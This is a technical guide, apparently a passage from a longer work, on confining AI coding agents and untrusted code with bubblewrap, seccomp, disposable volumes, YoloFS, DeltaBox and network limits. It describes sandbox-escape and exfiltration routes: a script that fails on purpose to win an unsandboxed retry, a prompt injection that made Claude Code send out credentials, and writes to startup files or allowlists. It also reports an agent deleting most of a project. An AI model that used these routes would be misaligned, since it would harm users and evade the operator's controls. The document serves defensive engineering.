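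Linux divides root's powers into *capabilities*. For example, `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` lets a process mount filesystems, and `CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH` lets it read files regardless of their permissions. Dropping capabilities protects both the mounts and the file permissions. According to Arch Linux, bubblewrap leaves the sandboxed process with no capabilities by default.

The process could try to regain these powers by running a program such as `sudo`, which has a set-user-ID mark that makes it run with its owner's rights, usually root's. The `no_new_privs` flag makes the kernel ignore this mark for a process and all its descendants, and no process can turn the flag off. The process therefore cannot use a flaw in a set-user-ID program to switch accounts or regain dropped capabilities.

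#### User namespaces

A user namespace gives a group of processes its own user IDs and capabilities. A process can have every capability inside the namespace while remaining an ordinary user outside it. This lets bubblewrap build a set of mounts without root privileges.

Untrusted code could create a user namespace for the same purpose. The code would not gain root's rights over the host's files, but its new capabilities would let it reach parts of the kernel that ordinary processes can't use, and a bug there might let it escape. Salaün points out that `no_new_privs` does not stop code from creating user namespaces. Bubblewrap's `--disable-userns` option does, by setting a limit on their number that the code inside the sandbox can't raise.

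Ubuntu 24.04 and later stop bubblewrap from creating user namespaces unless the administrator grants an exception. Anthropic provides a security profile that exempts bubblewrap but not the commands it runs. Using this profile is better than lifting the restriction for every program on the machine.

#### System-call filters

Seccomp is a Linux feature that filters a process's system calls. It protects the kernel by reducing how much kernel code the process can reach. A filter for job 42 could forbid calls that mount filesystems, load kernel modules or inspect other processes, since a Python script that adds up a column needs none of them.

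A seccomp filter checks the number of each system call and its raw arguments. It can forbid `mount` entirely but can't forbid opening one particular file, because a path argument is only a memory address. Seccomp therefore can't replace mounts or Landlock. Bubblewrap loads a filter only if the launcher supplies one, and ArchWiki's *Bubblewrap* warns that the program does not provide a full sandbox by default.

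#### Mount options

An operator can attach restrictions to the filesystem that holds a workspace:

- `nosuid` makes the kernel ignore set-user-ID marks on its files, which protects the job's account limits even if `no_new_privs` is missing.
- `nodev` disables device files. A working device file for the disk could expose every file on it, whatever their permissions.
- `noexec` stops the kernel from running programs stored there.

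`noexec` gives limited protection because it doesn't stop interpreters from running scripts. The command `python3 analyse.py` still works because the program being run is Python, in `/usr`, which only reads the script as a file. The option also breaks jobs that compile a program and then run it. Job 42 can use all three options, but a coding agent usually has to do without `noexec`.

According to *mount_namespaces(7)*, the kernel locks read-only, `nosuid` and `noexec` settings when a less privileged namespace inherits them, so untrusted code can't remove them by creating its own namespace.

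#### Control sockets

A Unix socket lets programs on the same machine communicate, often through a special file. Docker's background service listens at `/var/run/docker.sock` and starts containers on request. The service normally runs as root and can attach any host directory to a container, so a process with access to the socket can have the service reach host files for it without leaving its own sandbox. Anthropic warns that access to this socket effectively gives access to the host.

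Mounting the socket read-only does not help, because connecting to a service doesn't change the socket's file. The sandbox should contain no such socket. Some Unix sockets have a name but no file, so a mount namespace can't hide them, but a separate network namespace can. Newer versions of Landlock can also block connections to them.

### A launch configuration for job 42

The operator creates an account, `job42`, that owns `/work/42` and has no rights to the other jobs' files. The launcher runs this command under that account:

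```bash
bwrap \
  --unshare-user --unshare-all --disable-userns \
  --die-with-parent --new-session \
  --clearenv --setenv PATH /usr/bin --setenv HOME /work/42 \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib \
  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev \
  --size 268435456 --tmpfs /tmp \
  --bind /work/42 /work/42 \
  --remount-ro / \
  --chdir /work/42 \
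  --seccomp 10 \
  python3 analyse.py 10< /etc/sandbox/job.bpf
```

| Options | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `--unshare-user --unshare-all` | Give the job its own users, processes and network, so it can't see the harness's processes or use the host's network |
| `--disable-userns` | Prevents the code from creating further user namespaces; requires the explicit `--unshare-user` |
| `--die-with-parent` | Kills the job's processes if bubblewrap or the launcher dies |
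| `--new-session` | Disconnects the job from the operator's terminal, into which it could otherwise type commands |
| `--clearenv`, `--setenv` | Remove inherited environment variables, which may contain passwords, and set the two the job needs |
| `--ro-bind`, `--symlink` | Provide programs and libraries under their usual names |
| `--proc`, `--dev` | Provide process information for this job only and a few harmless devices |
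| `--size`, `--tmpfs` | Provide a scratch directory of at most 256 MiB |
| `--bind` | Provides the workspace, the only host directory that the job can change |
| `--remount-ro /` | Makes the in-memory root directory read-only |
| `--seccomp 10` | Loads a compiled filter from the file opened as number 10 |

The operator has to write and compile the filter separately. Some Linux distributions also need a few files from `/etc`. The operator can add these individually with further `--ro-bind` options, because adding all of `/etc` would expose more than the job needs. The `--dev` option leaves a small writable area in memory, so the job still needs an overall memory limit.

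A small mistake in this command, such as writing `--bind /work /work`, could let the job see every customer's directory, although file permissions should still protect the other jobs' files. The operator should test the configuration from inside the sandbox. `ls /work` should print only `42`, and attempts to create a file in `/usr` or a new user namespace should fail.

The command confines one script. The launcher can confine a whole session by starting the agent's shell the same way, and it can also start the harness's file tools inside the sandbox.

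### What agent products do by default

Zhong and colleagues compared the protections in six harnesses. In the table below, "project" means the directory where the user starts the agent, and the two middle columns describe the built-in file tools.

| Harness | Inside the project | Outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks | Opt-in (bubblewrap) |
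| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, denies writing | On, with fallback (Landlock) |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Denies | Opt-in (Docker) |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, with fallback (Landlock) |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Denies | Opt-in (bubblewrap) |

Anthropic's documentation matches the row for Claude Code. The other rows are based on the researchers' own survey, and a new release can change any of these defaults.

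By this account, only Codex and Cursor confine shell commands by default. Gemini CLI and Copilot have the strictest rules for built-in tools that access files outside the project, but those rules don't apply to shell commands such as `cat` unless the optional sandbox is on. Both filter shell commands instead. Copilot has 122 default filter rules in 5,600 lines of code, while Cursor has none and depends on its sandbox.

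#### What Claude Code's sandbox covers

Once the user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, shell commands can write only to the working directory and its subdirectories. They can still read almost every file on the computer, including SSH keys and cloud passwords, unless the user denies access to the directories that hold them. Anthropic documents settings that block reading from the home directory except for the project.

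Broad read access makes the sandbox easier to use, because compilers, libraries and settings are scattered across the disk. A command that only reads also can't damage anything. But if the command can read a secret key, only the network restrictions stop it from sending the key to an attacker. Job 42 doesn't need broad read access, so its configuration hides everything outside `/usr` and the workspace.

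Claude Code's sandbox applies to commands from the Bash, PowerShell and Monitor tools. The built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (the user's automatic scripts) run outside it. Anthropic therefore considers the sandbox insufficient by itself for unattended work, and recommends running all of Claude Code inside the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code does not run as root if the user has switched off permission prompts.

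The sandbox makes agents less tiresome to supervise. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. The post does not explain how Anthropic measured this, and the figure does not show how much harm the sandbox prevented.

### When the sandbox cannot run a command

If a sandbox can't start because a component is missing or the system doesn't support it, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. The `failIfUnavailable` setting instead prevents Claude Code from starting.

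If the sandbox blocks something a command needs, Claude may examine the error and propose rerunning the command outside the sandbox, which requires the user's approval. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` removes this option, although commands on a list of exceptions still run outside the sandbox.

The case for a fallback is that sandboxes often block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues count 41 reports in which the sandbox was a poor fit for the task, including some where it blocked test suites, builds or access to a graphics processor. A user who can't get past such a failure may turn the sandbox off for good. Running one command outside the sandbox exposes the machine briefly, and the other commands stay confined. Anthropic likewise presents the retry as an alternative to failing the task or switching off the sandbox.

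The researchers report that repeated requests to run commands unsandboxed pushed users to disable the sandbox entirely, which the fallback is supposed to prevent. Users also have to judge each command by its text alone, which may not show its effects.

Untrusted code can exploit this as well. A malicious build script could deliberately fail with a permission error so that the harness proposes rerunning it outside the sandbox. If the user agrees, the script can then do its damage.

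If a tool needs to write to a directory that the sandbox blocks, such as `~/.kube`, it is usually better to allow that directory and keep every other restriction than to run the tool outside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends this approach, but it doesn't work for programs that are incompatible with the sandbox, such as `docker`. The documented solution is to run `docker` outside the sandbox, where it can use the control socket that the sandbox was meant to block.

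On a developer's laptop, a retry that requires approval is defensible if it is rare and the user understands the command. Starting without a sandbox after only a warning is harder to defend, because the user asked for protection and may not notice it is missing. Nobody is watching job 42 to approve a retry or read a warning, so the launcher should stop the job and report the error.

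## Disposable volumes and size caps

The launch configuration for job 42 leaves one host directory, `/work/42`, writable. Untrusted code can delete or overwrite anything in that directory, or fill it up, so the operator makes it a disposable volume that lasts only as long as the job. The customer's original archive stays outside it, where the job can't reach it.

### Isolated, ephemeral and reversible storage

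"Throwaway" storage can mean three different things. Storage is isolated if the code using it can't reach other jobs' files and other jobs can't reach its files. It is ephemeral if nothing in it survives the task, and reversible if somebody can undo a change and recover the earlier contents. Each property can occur without the other two:

| Storage | Isolated | Ephemeral | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
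| A private disk that a customer keeps from job to job, without backups | yes | no | no |
| A scratch directory in memory that all jobs share and a restart empties | no | yes | no |
| A project directory that a whole team can change, with hourly snapshots | no | no | yes |

The goals of ephemeral and reversible storage can conflict. If a job writes a password to disk and then deletes it, a snapshot may preserve the password for months. With an ephemeral volume, if the agent deletes `sales.csv` halfway through job 42, the harness can only unpack the archive again and restart the work. Restarting is acceptable for a job of a few minutes, but less so for an agent that has been changing a codebase all day.

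### The life of a volume

To create the volume for job 42, the operator can mount a tmpfs, a filesystem that keeps its files in memory:

```bash
mkdir /work/42
mount -t tmpfs \
  -o size=1G,nr_inodes=100k,noswap,mode=700,uid=1042,nosuid,nodev \
  tmpfs /work/42
```

`size` and `nr_inodes` are size caps. `mode` and `uid` reserve the directory for the account `job42` (user ID 1042 in this example). `nosuid` and `nodev` are the mount restrictions from the previous section.

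The harness then unpacks the archive into the volume before any untrusted process starts. It should do this under the job's account so that the job can use the files. It should also unpack directly into the volume, because a temporary copy elsewhere would not count toward the size cap. The launcher then starts the sandbox, and the agent does its work.

When the agent finishes, the launcher stops all of the job's processes, and the harness copies out only the files the task was supposed to produce, in this case `summary.txt`. It checks that each is an ordinary file and not a link. Copying the whole directory would also bring out anything else the code had left there.

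Finally, the operator destroys the volume by unmounting it. This discards the contents, according to the Linux man page *tmpfs(5)*, so the harness must first confirm that the export succeeded. The operator must also destroy the volume when a job crashes or times out. A cleanup command at the end of the job's script may never run in those cases, so a separate program should regularly check for abandoned volumes.

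A tmpfs uses memory only for the files it currently holds, so a 1 GiB cap doesn't reserve 1 GiB. When memory runs short, the kernel can move some of them to swap space on disk, where the customer's data might remain after the job. The `noswap` option, available since Linux 6.4, prevents this, but the kernel then has to keep all the files in memory.

### One edit and one deletion in overlayfs

Memory is too small for some jobs, and copying a large project for every task takes time. A copy-on-write layer avoids most of the copying by leaving the originals in place and storing only the changes. On Linux, overlayfs does this by presenting a lower and an upper directory tree as a single tree and writing all the job's changes to the upper one.

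Suppose the operator has unpacked the customer's archive into `/inputs/42`. This command shows the files to the job at `/work/42`:

```bash
mount -t overlay overlay \
  -o lowerdir=/inputs/42,upperdir=/vol/42/upper,workdir=/vol/42/scratch \
  /work/42
```

The script adds a line to `sales.csv` and then deletes `notes.txt`:

| Moment | Lower tree | Upper tree | What the job sees |
|---|---|---|---|
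| Start | `sales.csv`, `notes.txt` | (empty) | `sales.csv`, `notes.txt` |
| After the edit | unchanged | changed copy of `sales.csv` | changed `sales.csv`, `notes.txt` |
| After the deletion | unchanged | changed copy of `sales.csv`, whiteout for `notes.txt` | changed `sales.csv` |

Brown's *Overlay Filesystem* describes how the kernel handles each step. When the script opens `sales.csv` for writing, the kernel creates a file in the upper tree with the same owner, permissions and date, then copies the contents into it. From then on, the job reads and writes the copy. When the script deletes a file, the kernel puts a whiteout in the upper tree, a marker that hides the file of the same name in the lower tree. The operator destroys the volume by unmounting the overlay and deleting `/vol/42`, which leaves the files in `/inputs/42` unchanged.

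This also solves a problem with hard links from an earlier section. If a file in the lower tree is a hard link to one of the operator's files, a write from the job changes the copy in the upper tree, not the operator's file.

The kernel copies the whole file to the upper tree even if the script changes only one byte, or opens the file for writing and changes nothing. A job that adds a line to each of two 700 MB files therefore stores 1.4 GB there, which exceeds a 1 GiB cap. Deleting a lower file frees no space.

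Several jobs can share a lower tree, which Brown calls a very common practice, but each needs its own upper tree. The operator must not change the shared tree while any job is using it, because overlayfs does not define what the jobs would then see. To update libraries that jobs share, the operator should create a new directory for later jobs and leave the old one unchanged until the current jobs end.

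Overlayfs has a `volatile` option that suits disposable volumes. It saves time by not forcing data to disk, but a crash may leave the upper tree damaged. To prevent a damaged volume from being reused by mistake, overlayfs leaves a marker in the work directory and refuses to mount the same layers again while the marker is there.

Another option, `metacopy`, delays copying a file's contents when a program changes only the file's permissions or owner. Brown warns against using it with untrusted layers, because a specially prepared file could expose other files in the lower tree. An operator who accepts filesystem layers from customers should leave `metacopy` off.

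### Snapshots and virtual disks

A snapshot records the state of a filesystem or disk at one moment. Btrfs and ZFS, two filesystems with built-in snapshots, save space by sharing unchanged blocks between versions. LVM, Linux's tool for managing disk volumes, takes snapshots below the filesystem. An operator can prepare a volume once, take a snapshot, and give each job a writable copy of the snapshot.

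Restoring a snapshot can undo more than intended. As Zhong and colleagues point out, restoring a whole filesystem also discards changes that the user made in the meantime. The operator may also have to move existing data to a new filesystem before using snapshots.

A virtual machine usually has a virtual disk, which the host stores as an ordinary file. The operator can give each machine a thin layer over a shared base image and delete the layer afterwards. This makes the whole operating system disposable, including its settings and installed packages. Deleting the layer doesn't undo changes to any host directory the operator has shared with the machine.

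Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, compare typical times for saving and restoring a sandbox by several methods:

| Method | Save | Restore | Covers running processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the directory | 100 ms–10 s | 100 ms–10 s | no |
| Saving a Docker container's changes as an image | 50 ms–10 s | 1–10 s | no |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s | no |
| Firecracker virtual machine snapshot | 200 ms–2 s | 120–700 ms | yes, but the disk needs its own snapshot |

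For job 42, which creates one volume and destroys it once, any of these is fast enough.

### Storage that is less disposable than it looks

A shared package cache can undo the separation between jobs. If `/work/42/cache` is a writable mount that job 41 also uses, code in job 41 can replace a package that job 42 later installs. The cache survives when the operator destroys the volumes, and data job 42 writes there doesn't count towards its volume's cap. The operator can mount the cache read-only and let a trusted program fill it. If jobs must add packages themselves, the cache can be the lower tree of an overlay, with a separate upper tree for each job.

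Some services reuse a running sandbox for a second user because starting a new one takes time. The second user may then inherit the first user's files in `/tmp`, changed shell settings or a program that is still running. Resetting the files is not enough because, as Dong and colleagues explain, a process that survives a file rollback still has the old contents in its memory. A process that served the first user could therefore reveal that user's data to the second. The service should give each user a new sandbox. It can save time by preparing sandboxes in advance, as long as they have never held any user's data.

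On a developer's laptop, the sandbox often has a writable mount of the real project. Destroying such a sandbox removes its temporary files but doesn't restore the project. In 58% of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues collected, the damage was inside the project, where this kind of sandbox permits every write. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

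Git only partly protects a project from an agent that deletes files. It doesn't save uncommitted work or ignored files, which are often large or contain passwords. The history is in an ordinary directory, `.git`, which the agent can delete along with everything else. It is safer to give the agent a copy of the project in a disposable volume and review the changes before copying them back.

Processes that outlive the task can keep a volume from being deleted. An unmount normally fails while a process has a file open in the volume. Linux also has a "lazy" unmount, which detaches the volume from `/work/42` immediately but keeps the storage until the last process stops using it. An operator who uses it to avoid the error may think the data is gone while a background process is still reading it. Job 42 has its own process namespace, so when the launcher kills the first process in it, the kernel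 kills all the others. The launcher should do this before the export and treat a failed unmount as a sign that a process is still running.

### YoloFS: holding changes back for review

Zhong and colleagues propose YoloFS, a filesystem that makes an agent's changes to a real project reversible. It sits on top of the computer's normal filesystem and is the root directory for every command the agent runs.

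Staging is the part of YoloFS that holds changes back. When a command changes a file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and directs the agent to the copy. A table in memory records whether each changed path now leads to a stored copy, an original file or nothing. Renaming a file only changes the table, whereas overlayfs copies a renamed file's contents to the upper tree. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of the changes and either commits them to the real disk or discards them, neither of which the agent can do.

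YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the result looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot. The abandoned changes stay in the record, so the user can review them and the agent can return to them.

Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS controls access to files as well. Each path has one of five policies:

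| Policy | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | permitted | permitted, into staging |
| `write-ask` | permitted | asks the user |
| `read-only` | permitted | refused |
| `ask` | asks the user | asks the user |
| `deny` | refused | refused |

When a command reaches a path that needs a decision, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user about that file. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access. The user can add an answer to the policy as a rule for later commands.

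#### Tasks with hidden side effects

The researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command also did damage. In one, a code formatter deleted documentation, and in another, a program meant to check code for errors deleted source files. The damage was visible in a short script in some tasks and hidden in a compiled program in others. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran the tasks with and without YoloFS, and three other agents ran them without it.

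| Agent | Result in 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Undid the damage in 8; accepted it in 3, where it stayed in staging |
| Claude Code | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 |
| Codex | Asked the user to run the command outside its sandbox in all 11 |
| Copilot | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 |
| Gemini | Damage in 9; failed to run the command in 2 |

Without being told to look for damage, the agent noticed the deletions in the summary that YoloFS printed after each command. In the formatter task, it compared the files, went back to the snapshot, read the script and concluded that the script was destructive.

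The three failures had more plausible effects. A deployment script copied the source code to a new directory and deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. An installer replaced the project's settings, including a file of passwords and keys, with standard values. A repair program reset two configuration files, and the agent decided the resets were the expected fixes.

In those cases, YoloFS relies on the user to reject the changes. The benchmark used a program to answer the prompts, so it doesn't show whether people would notice them. Users who approve everything to avoid answering prompts may also approve a long list of changes without reading it. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot in the summary. A real build can change thousands of files, so the agent's success rate would probably be lower.

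#### Routine tasks and speed

To test whether YoloFS disrupts ordinary work, the researchers also ran 112 tasks, each with a single operation such as copying a file or searching a directory. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. Users had to respond an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, down from 0.9 without it, because YoloFS prompted them only about files outside the project. Codex with YoloFS succeeded in 100% of the tasks, also with an average of 0.4 responses.

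YoloFS read and wrote a large file at nearly the same speed as ext4, the usual Linux filesystem. In a test based on real changes to the Linux kernel, it took 3.5 seconds longer than ext4 and spent that extra time committing more than 100,000 files. Overlayfs was 18% slower than YoloFS in the same test and could hold at most about 50 snapshots.

YoloFS keeps staged files and old versions on the computer's normal disk. Code that writes without limit can still fill that disk, even if the user later discards everything, so staging needs a size cap too.

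### DeltaBox: rollback in milliseconds

Some agents solve a problem by trying several approaches and returning to an earlier state when one fails. Others train on many copies of the same starting state. Both kinds save and restore their sandboxes so often that the delay becomes a large part of the running time. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a software-repair agent averaged 26.4 saves and 27.8 restores per run.

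The DeltaBox system saves only the differences between one step and the next, because little changes between them. On average, a step changed 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the files.

DeltaBox handles files by extending overlayfs. Ordinary overlayfs fixes its list of layers at mount time, so adding one means unmounting the filesystem and closing every open file. DeltaBox can change the list while programs are running. To save a checkpoint, it makes the current upper layer read-only and puts an empty one on top. To go back, it selects the earlier checkpoint's layers and adds a new empty one. This takes 0.19 ms, however far back the checkpoint is. On a suitable filesystem, DeltaBox also copies only the 4 KB blocks that change, whereas ordinary overlayfs copies the whole file for a small edit.

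DeltaBox checkpoints processes with `fork`, the system call that duplicates a process. Duplication is quick because the copy shares the original's memory until one of them changes something. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox duplicates the process and freezes the copy. To return to a checkpoint, it switches the file layers and duplicates the frozen process, and the new copy continues from the checkpoint. In the background, DeltaBox also saves to disk what has changed in the process since the previous checkpoint, in case it has to remove the frozen process to free memory.

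A rollback has to restore files and processes together. DeltaBox takes a checkpoint only when the agent has finished an action and is waiting for the model's reply, so that no file is half-written. Saving a checkpoint takes 10.83 ms on average, which doesn't delay the agent because it is already waiting.

The researchers compared DeltaBox with five other methods on recorded runs of software repair tasks:

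| Method | Save (mean) | Restore (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the files and repeating all earlier actions | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| Incremental Firecracker snapshots with a disk snapshot | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| Copying the files and saving the process with CRIU | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

Saving and restoring took up 1–2% of total run time with DeltaBox, compared with 41.5% with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, which both run agents in virtual machines. A DeltaBox restore takes 9.29 ms if DeltaBox has already removed the frozen process.

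Part of this advantage comes from weaker separation. E2B and CubeSandbox save and restore a whole virtual machine for each attempt, while DeltaBox runs all the attempts at one task inside a single machine, where they share a kernel. Sharing a kernel is reasonable for one agent trying different repairs, but two customers' jobs need separate machines. DeltaBox also restores only the files in the task's own directory, so changes elsewhere in the machine remain after a restore.

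Frozen processes also take up memory. Without a limit, memory use grew to 4.7 times its starting level within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can cap the number of frozen processes and delete checkpoints that the agent can no longer return to.

Rolling back a sandbox cannot undo effects outside it. If the agent has changed a remote database or sent a message, restoring the sandbox doesn't reverse that action but does remove the agent's memory of it, so the agent may repeat it.

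### Bytes, files, file sizes and memory

A size cap has to limit several quantities, because code can exhaust one while using little of the others:

- A cap on bytes limits the total amount of data in the volume. It protects the shared disk from cases like the 851 GB output file in the first section.
- A cap on the number of files limits i-nodes, since every file, directory and symbolic link needs one. Empty files use almost no data, but a million of them can use up the i-nodes and stop other programs from creating files.
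- A cap on the size of one file stops a single runaway output. On Linux, the launcher can set it with `ulimit -f`. It doesn't limit the total, because the process can start another file.
- A cap on memory covers tmpfs files together with the memory of the job's programs.

By default, each tmpfs can grow to half of the machine's memory. On a server with 64 GiB, three jobs with their own tmpfs mounts could each fill 32 GiB, or 96 GiB in total. The Linux kernel documentation's *Tmpfs* warns that the machine will deadlock if its tmpfs mounts are too large. The kernel normally frees memory by killing a process when it runs out, but this doesn't delete the process's files, so they continue to take up memory. Setting `size` or `nr_inodes` to 0 removes the corresponding limit.

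Files in a job's tmpfs mounts count toward its memory cap, so the cap must be large enough to hold the full mounts and still leave room for the running programs. If job 42 may use 2 GiB of memory, with a 1 GiB workspace and 256 MiB for `/tmp`, its programs still have 768 MiB when both mounts are full. With a memory cap of only 1 GiB, the kernel might kill the script before the workspace reached its limit, and the operator would see a crash instead of a "disk full" error.

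### Limits that refuse a write and limits that act later

Some size caps block any write that would exceed the limit, while others let the write succeed and take effect only when a monitoring program detects the excess.

| Cap | What it counts | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| tmpfs `size` and `nr_inodes` | Bytes and files in one mount | The write fails at once |
| Project quota, hard limit | Bytes and files in one directory tree | The write fails at once |
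| Project quota, soft limit | The same | Writes succeed until a grace period ends |
| Docker's `size` storage option | Bytes in the container's writable layer | The write fails at once |
| Kubernetes `emptyDir` in memory | Bytes in the volume | The write fails at once |
| Kubernetes `emptyDir` on disk | Bytes at the last measurement | The write succeeds, and Kubernetes later stops the job |

A project quota is a limit that ext4 and XFS, two common Linux filesystems, can apply to a directory tree. It suits volumes too large for memory and can also cap the upper tree of an overlay, because overlayfs stores its data in the filesystem that holds that tree. The operator should set the hard limit, because a soft limit alone would let a short job write any amount of data.

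Docker's option works with its `overlay2` storage driver only if the underlying disk uses XFS with project quotas switched on. It limits only the files that the container writes to its own root filesystem, so if `/work/42` is a separate mount, the operator needs another cap there.

Kubernetes, which runs containers on many machines, groups containers into pods. An `emptyDir` is a directory that Kubernetes creates for one pod and deletes when the pod is removed from the machine. The directory keeps its contents if a container crashes and restarts in the same pod, so an operator who wants a clean volume for each job has to start a new pod each time.

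An `emptyDir` in memory is a tmpfs. Kubernetes' design proposal *KEP-1967* sets its size to the operator's `sizeLimit`, or to the memory available to the pod if there is no `sizeLimit`. For an `emptyDir` on disk, the kubelet, a program that runs on each machine, periodically measures the pod's storage and removes the pod if it has used too much. If the kubelet measured every 10 seconds and a job wrote 500 MB per second, the job could exceed its limit by 5 GB before the kubelet detected it. According to Kubernetes' *Local ephemeral storage*, the same storage can also hold container images, logs and the writable layers of other containers, so one job's excess can affect other jobs.

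This kind of limit is adequate for programs that use too much space by mistake, as long as the disk has spare room. For untrusted code, the operator should choose a cap that blocks any write that would exceed it.

If the volume fills up while the script is saving `summary.txt`, the file may contain only the first part of the summary. The harness should therefore export the result only if the job reports success, and should tell the customer when a job runs out of space.

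### How much fits in 1 GiB

A cap of 1 GiB (1,073,741,824 bytes) allows 262,144 files of 4 KiB each. A tmpfs normally stores data in units of 4 KiB, so the same number of one-byte files would also fill the volume. A filesystem on disk holds somewhat fewer because it needs part of the space for its own records.

With 4 KiB files, the volume for job 42 reaches its inode limit before its size cap. Its `nr_inodes=100k` option allows 102,400 files, directories and links, so the job can store about 400 MiB before the kernel refuses to create another file. This limit is plenty for an archive of sales figures, but a JavaScript project with many small dependencies might need a higher one.

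Archives can expand greatly when extracted. DEFLATE, the compression method in most ZIP and gzip files, replaces repeated data with instructions to copy earlier data. Each instruction takes up at least 2 bits and copies at most 258 bytes, or 2,064 bits, so the maximum expansion is 1,032 to 1. A 10 MB archive can grow to about 10.3 GB, nearly ten times the cap, and an archive of just over 1 MB can fill the volume.

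The harness can't rely on this ratio as an upper limit. Other compression methods expand further, an archive can contain more archives, and several entries in a ZIP file can share the same compressed data. It is safer to count the bytes that come out. This function can replace `shutil.copyfileobj` in the extractor from the section on directory traversal:

```python
def copy_limited(source, out, remaining):
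    while chunk := source.read(64 * 1024):
        remaining -= len(chunk)
        if remaining < 0:
            raise ValueError("data exceeds the size limit")
        out.write(chunk)
    return remaining
```

The extractor passes each result to the next call, so the limit applies to the whole archive. A limit of 800 MiB would leave the agent some room for its own files. Without this function, the volume's cap would still stop the extraction, and the failure would affect only job 42. With it, the harness can reject the archive with a clear message before the agent starts.

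### Sparse files

A sparse file has gaps that the filesystem doesn't store. When a program reads a gap, the kernel returns zeros. A script can create a 1 TiB file that contains no data and fits in a 1 GiB volume. `ls -l` shows the full size, while `du` shows the space the file uses on disk. Virtual disks and databases often use sparse files for legitimate reasons.

Caps on bytes count only stored data, so they allow a sparse file with a full size of 1 TiB. A simple copying program reads the file's empty regions as zeros and writes them out, so exporting the file could put 1 TiB on the operator's disk. A cap on the size of a single file catches this because it applies to the full size.

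Tar archives can also contain sparse files. Python's `tarfile` module fills the gaps with zeros when a program reads such a file, so a tiny archive can produce far more data than DEFLATE's compression ratio alone would allow. `copy_limited` counts these zeros and stops when it reaches its limit.

### Separate caps for results and logs

The volume's cap doesn't protect the places outside it where the harness stores data from the job, such as the directory for exported results. Without export limits, a thousand jobs that each fill a 1 GiB volume could add 1,000 GiB to that directory. A text summary needs perhaps 1 MB, so the harness can export `summary.txt` using `copy_limited` with a 1 MB limit. If the job may return more than one file, the harness should also limit the number of files.

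Logs have the same problem. Whatever the script prints goes to the harness, which usually saves it outside the volume. A loop that prints one line forever can fill the operator's disk while `/work/42` stays almost empty. If the harness stops reading at its limit, the script will soon hang while trying to print, so the harness should discard the rest of the output or end the job.

Kubernetes limits logs by rotation, starting a new file when the current one is full and deleting the oldest. *Kubernetes ephemeral storage* gives the default as five files of 10 MiB for each container, or about 50 MiB. Rotation keeps the newest lines, so untrusted code can push out earlier messages by printing a lot of text. For job 42, the harness can keep the first and last few megabytes of output, and should record the agent's commands in a separate log that the output can't displace.

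## Cutting off network egress

Destroying the volume for job 42 removes everything the code stored there, but not any copies it has already sent to another machine. The launch configuration for job 42 therefore blocks all egress. Many agents need some network access, for example to install packages or run tests against an online service, so their operators must decide which traffic to allow.

### Why file limits need network limits

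Job 42 must read `sales.csv` to do its work, so even perfect file confinement can't keep untrusted code from reading the customer's figures. If the sandbox has an ordinary network connection, the code can also send out what it reads, because Linux lets any process connect to another computer. The operator can't delete the figures once they are on somebody else's server.

The operator can keep keys and passwords out of the sandbox so that untrusted code can't steal them. But the customer's data has to be there, so the operator can protect it only by stopping the code from sending it out.

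A model can't be relied on to refuse to send confidential data. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes an internal test in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside server. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs, though that figure is for one carefully written prompt, not for attacks in general. The instructions came from the user, so little marked them as suspicious, but a network block would still have stopped the transfer.

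### Why network limits need file limits

Network restrictions also depend on filesystem restrictions. If a proxy reads its list of allowed domains from a file that the code can change, the code can add a domain. Anthropic therefore makes Claude Code's settings files read-only for sandboxed commands.

An empty network namespace, described below, has no such list to edit. The code can still get around it by writing to a file, such as a shell startup file or a Git hook, that another program will run outside the sandbox with the user's normal network access. The code can also send data out by saving a file in a writable folder that a backup or synchronisation program uploads.

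Read access matters too, because code that can read a credential for an allowed service may be able to store data there or make the service contact other machines. Anthropic advises users who relax a file limit to check that the change doesn't undo a network restriction, and vice versa.

### A task with no secrets

Network access may expose secrets even when a job's workspace contains nothing confidential, such as when the job tests a public software library. On many cloud platforms, a machine can fetch temporary credentials from a fixed local address, and internal databases may accept any connection from inside the company's network.

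Outbound network access can also bring unwanted material into the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists prompt injection, malware, vulnerable code and material with licence restrictions among the risks for Codex. Code that looked harmless when the job started can download a second program or wait for commands from an attacker. It can also attack other people's systems, and those attacks would appear to come from the operator's address.

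The operator of this job can reasonably allow more outbound access than the operator of job 42. When there is nothing to leak, access to a few public package registries may be acceptable, as long as internal addresses remain blocked.

### No network at all

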